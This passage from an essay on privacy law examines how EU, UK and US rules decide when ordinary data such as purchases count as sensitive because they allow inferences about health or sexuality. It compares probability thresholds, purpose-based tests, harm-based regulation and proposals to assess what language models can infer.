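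The Court of Justice has largely chosen to treat data as sensitive if it allows sensitive facts to be inferred. Taken literally, *OT* makes every wedding announcement sensitive, because the couple's names suggest their sexual orientation. A supermarket would also need explicit consent to process its till receipts, since some of them point to an illness. In the Facebook case, the Court added that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rule. Regulators have not enforced the law this widely, and if they did, shops would find it very hard to keep accounts. But because regulators choose which violations to pursue, the protection is unpredictable for both companies and customers.

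American states that protect only data "revealing" a sensitive trait must also decide how broadly to read that word. A narrow reading would exclude the lotion purchases that Target used to help predict pregnancy, while a broad one would include them.

### Possible ways out

One answer is to require a minimum strength of evidence. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, has advised that an inference's status depends partly on how certain it is. Suppose the law treated data as health data once they made an illness more likely than not. In the earlier example, buying one product gives a 25 percent probability of illness, so the purchase would be ordinary data. Buying a second raises the probability to 84 percent, and both purchases would become sensitive. The shop could not know on the day of the first sale which rules applied, and the data's status could change again when an analyst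 found a new pattern. The first purchase alone would also be sensitive in a group where 20 percent of people were ill, because there it gives an 80 percent probability of illness.

A threshold also protects the wrong people, because it would restrict the insurer only when its conclusions were nearly always right and let it act freely on the weaker list of 650 customers, of whom 490 are healthy. Uncertain conclusions threaten privacy less, but they lead insurers to wrongly refuse more people.

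A second answer is to let the holder's purpose decide whether data count as sensitive. Colorado and Washington take roughly this approach, under which most data stay ordinary until a company uses them to infer something sensitive. The shop can run its tills without consent but needs consent for the health score. This avoids the problem better than a threshold does, because a conclusion is far easier to classify than the data behind it. For example, a pregnancy score is plainly about pregnancy, even though nobody can list all the purchases that might indicate it.

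This approach has two weaknesses. First, as with tiered consent, a firm can rename its conclusion, so the law has to look at what a score in effect picks out, as Washington's does by covering proxies. Second, until someone draws the inference, the data have only ordinary protection against thieves, governments and future owners. The European Court rejected intention as a test in the Facebook case partly for a similar reason, that the danger to people does not depend on what the company meant to find out. Data that are revealing by themselves, such as a medicine order or a genetic code, should therefore stay sensitive whatever their holder's purpose.

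Solove proposes regulating according to harm and risk instead, which removes the problem of classification. But a rule such as "do not create undue risk" is too vague for a company's lawyers to apply in advance, unlike a ban on using health data. The law can combine the two approaches by basing general duties on harm and banning a short list of specific inferences, as the EU's AI Act does for a few kinds of biometric inference.

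A more ambitious proposal, published in Tech Policy Press, would govern the capability to infer as well as the data, on the grounds that rights of access, correction and deletion presuppose existing data, whereas a language model can infer something sensitive about a person at any moment and keep no record of it. A shop assistant could ask a chatbot how to treat a customer and get advice based on her probable illness, without creating a health score that she could request. Developers would have to assess in advance what their systems can infer and what could follow. They cannot list every conclusion, any more than a privacy notice can, and the general knowledge that lets a model recognise an illness also makes it useful to doctors. Such assessments will probably do most good for products built for one task, such as screening tenants, where the developer knows who will be judged and what they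 stand to lose.
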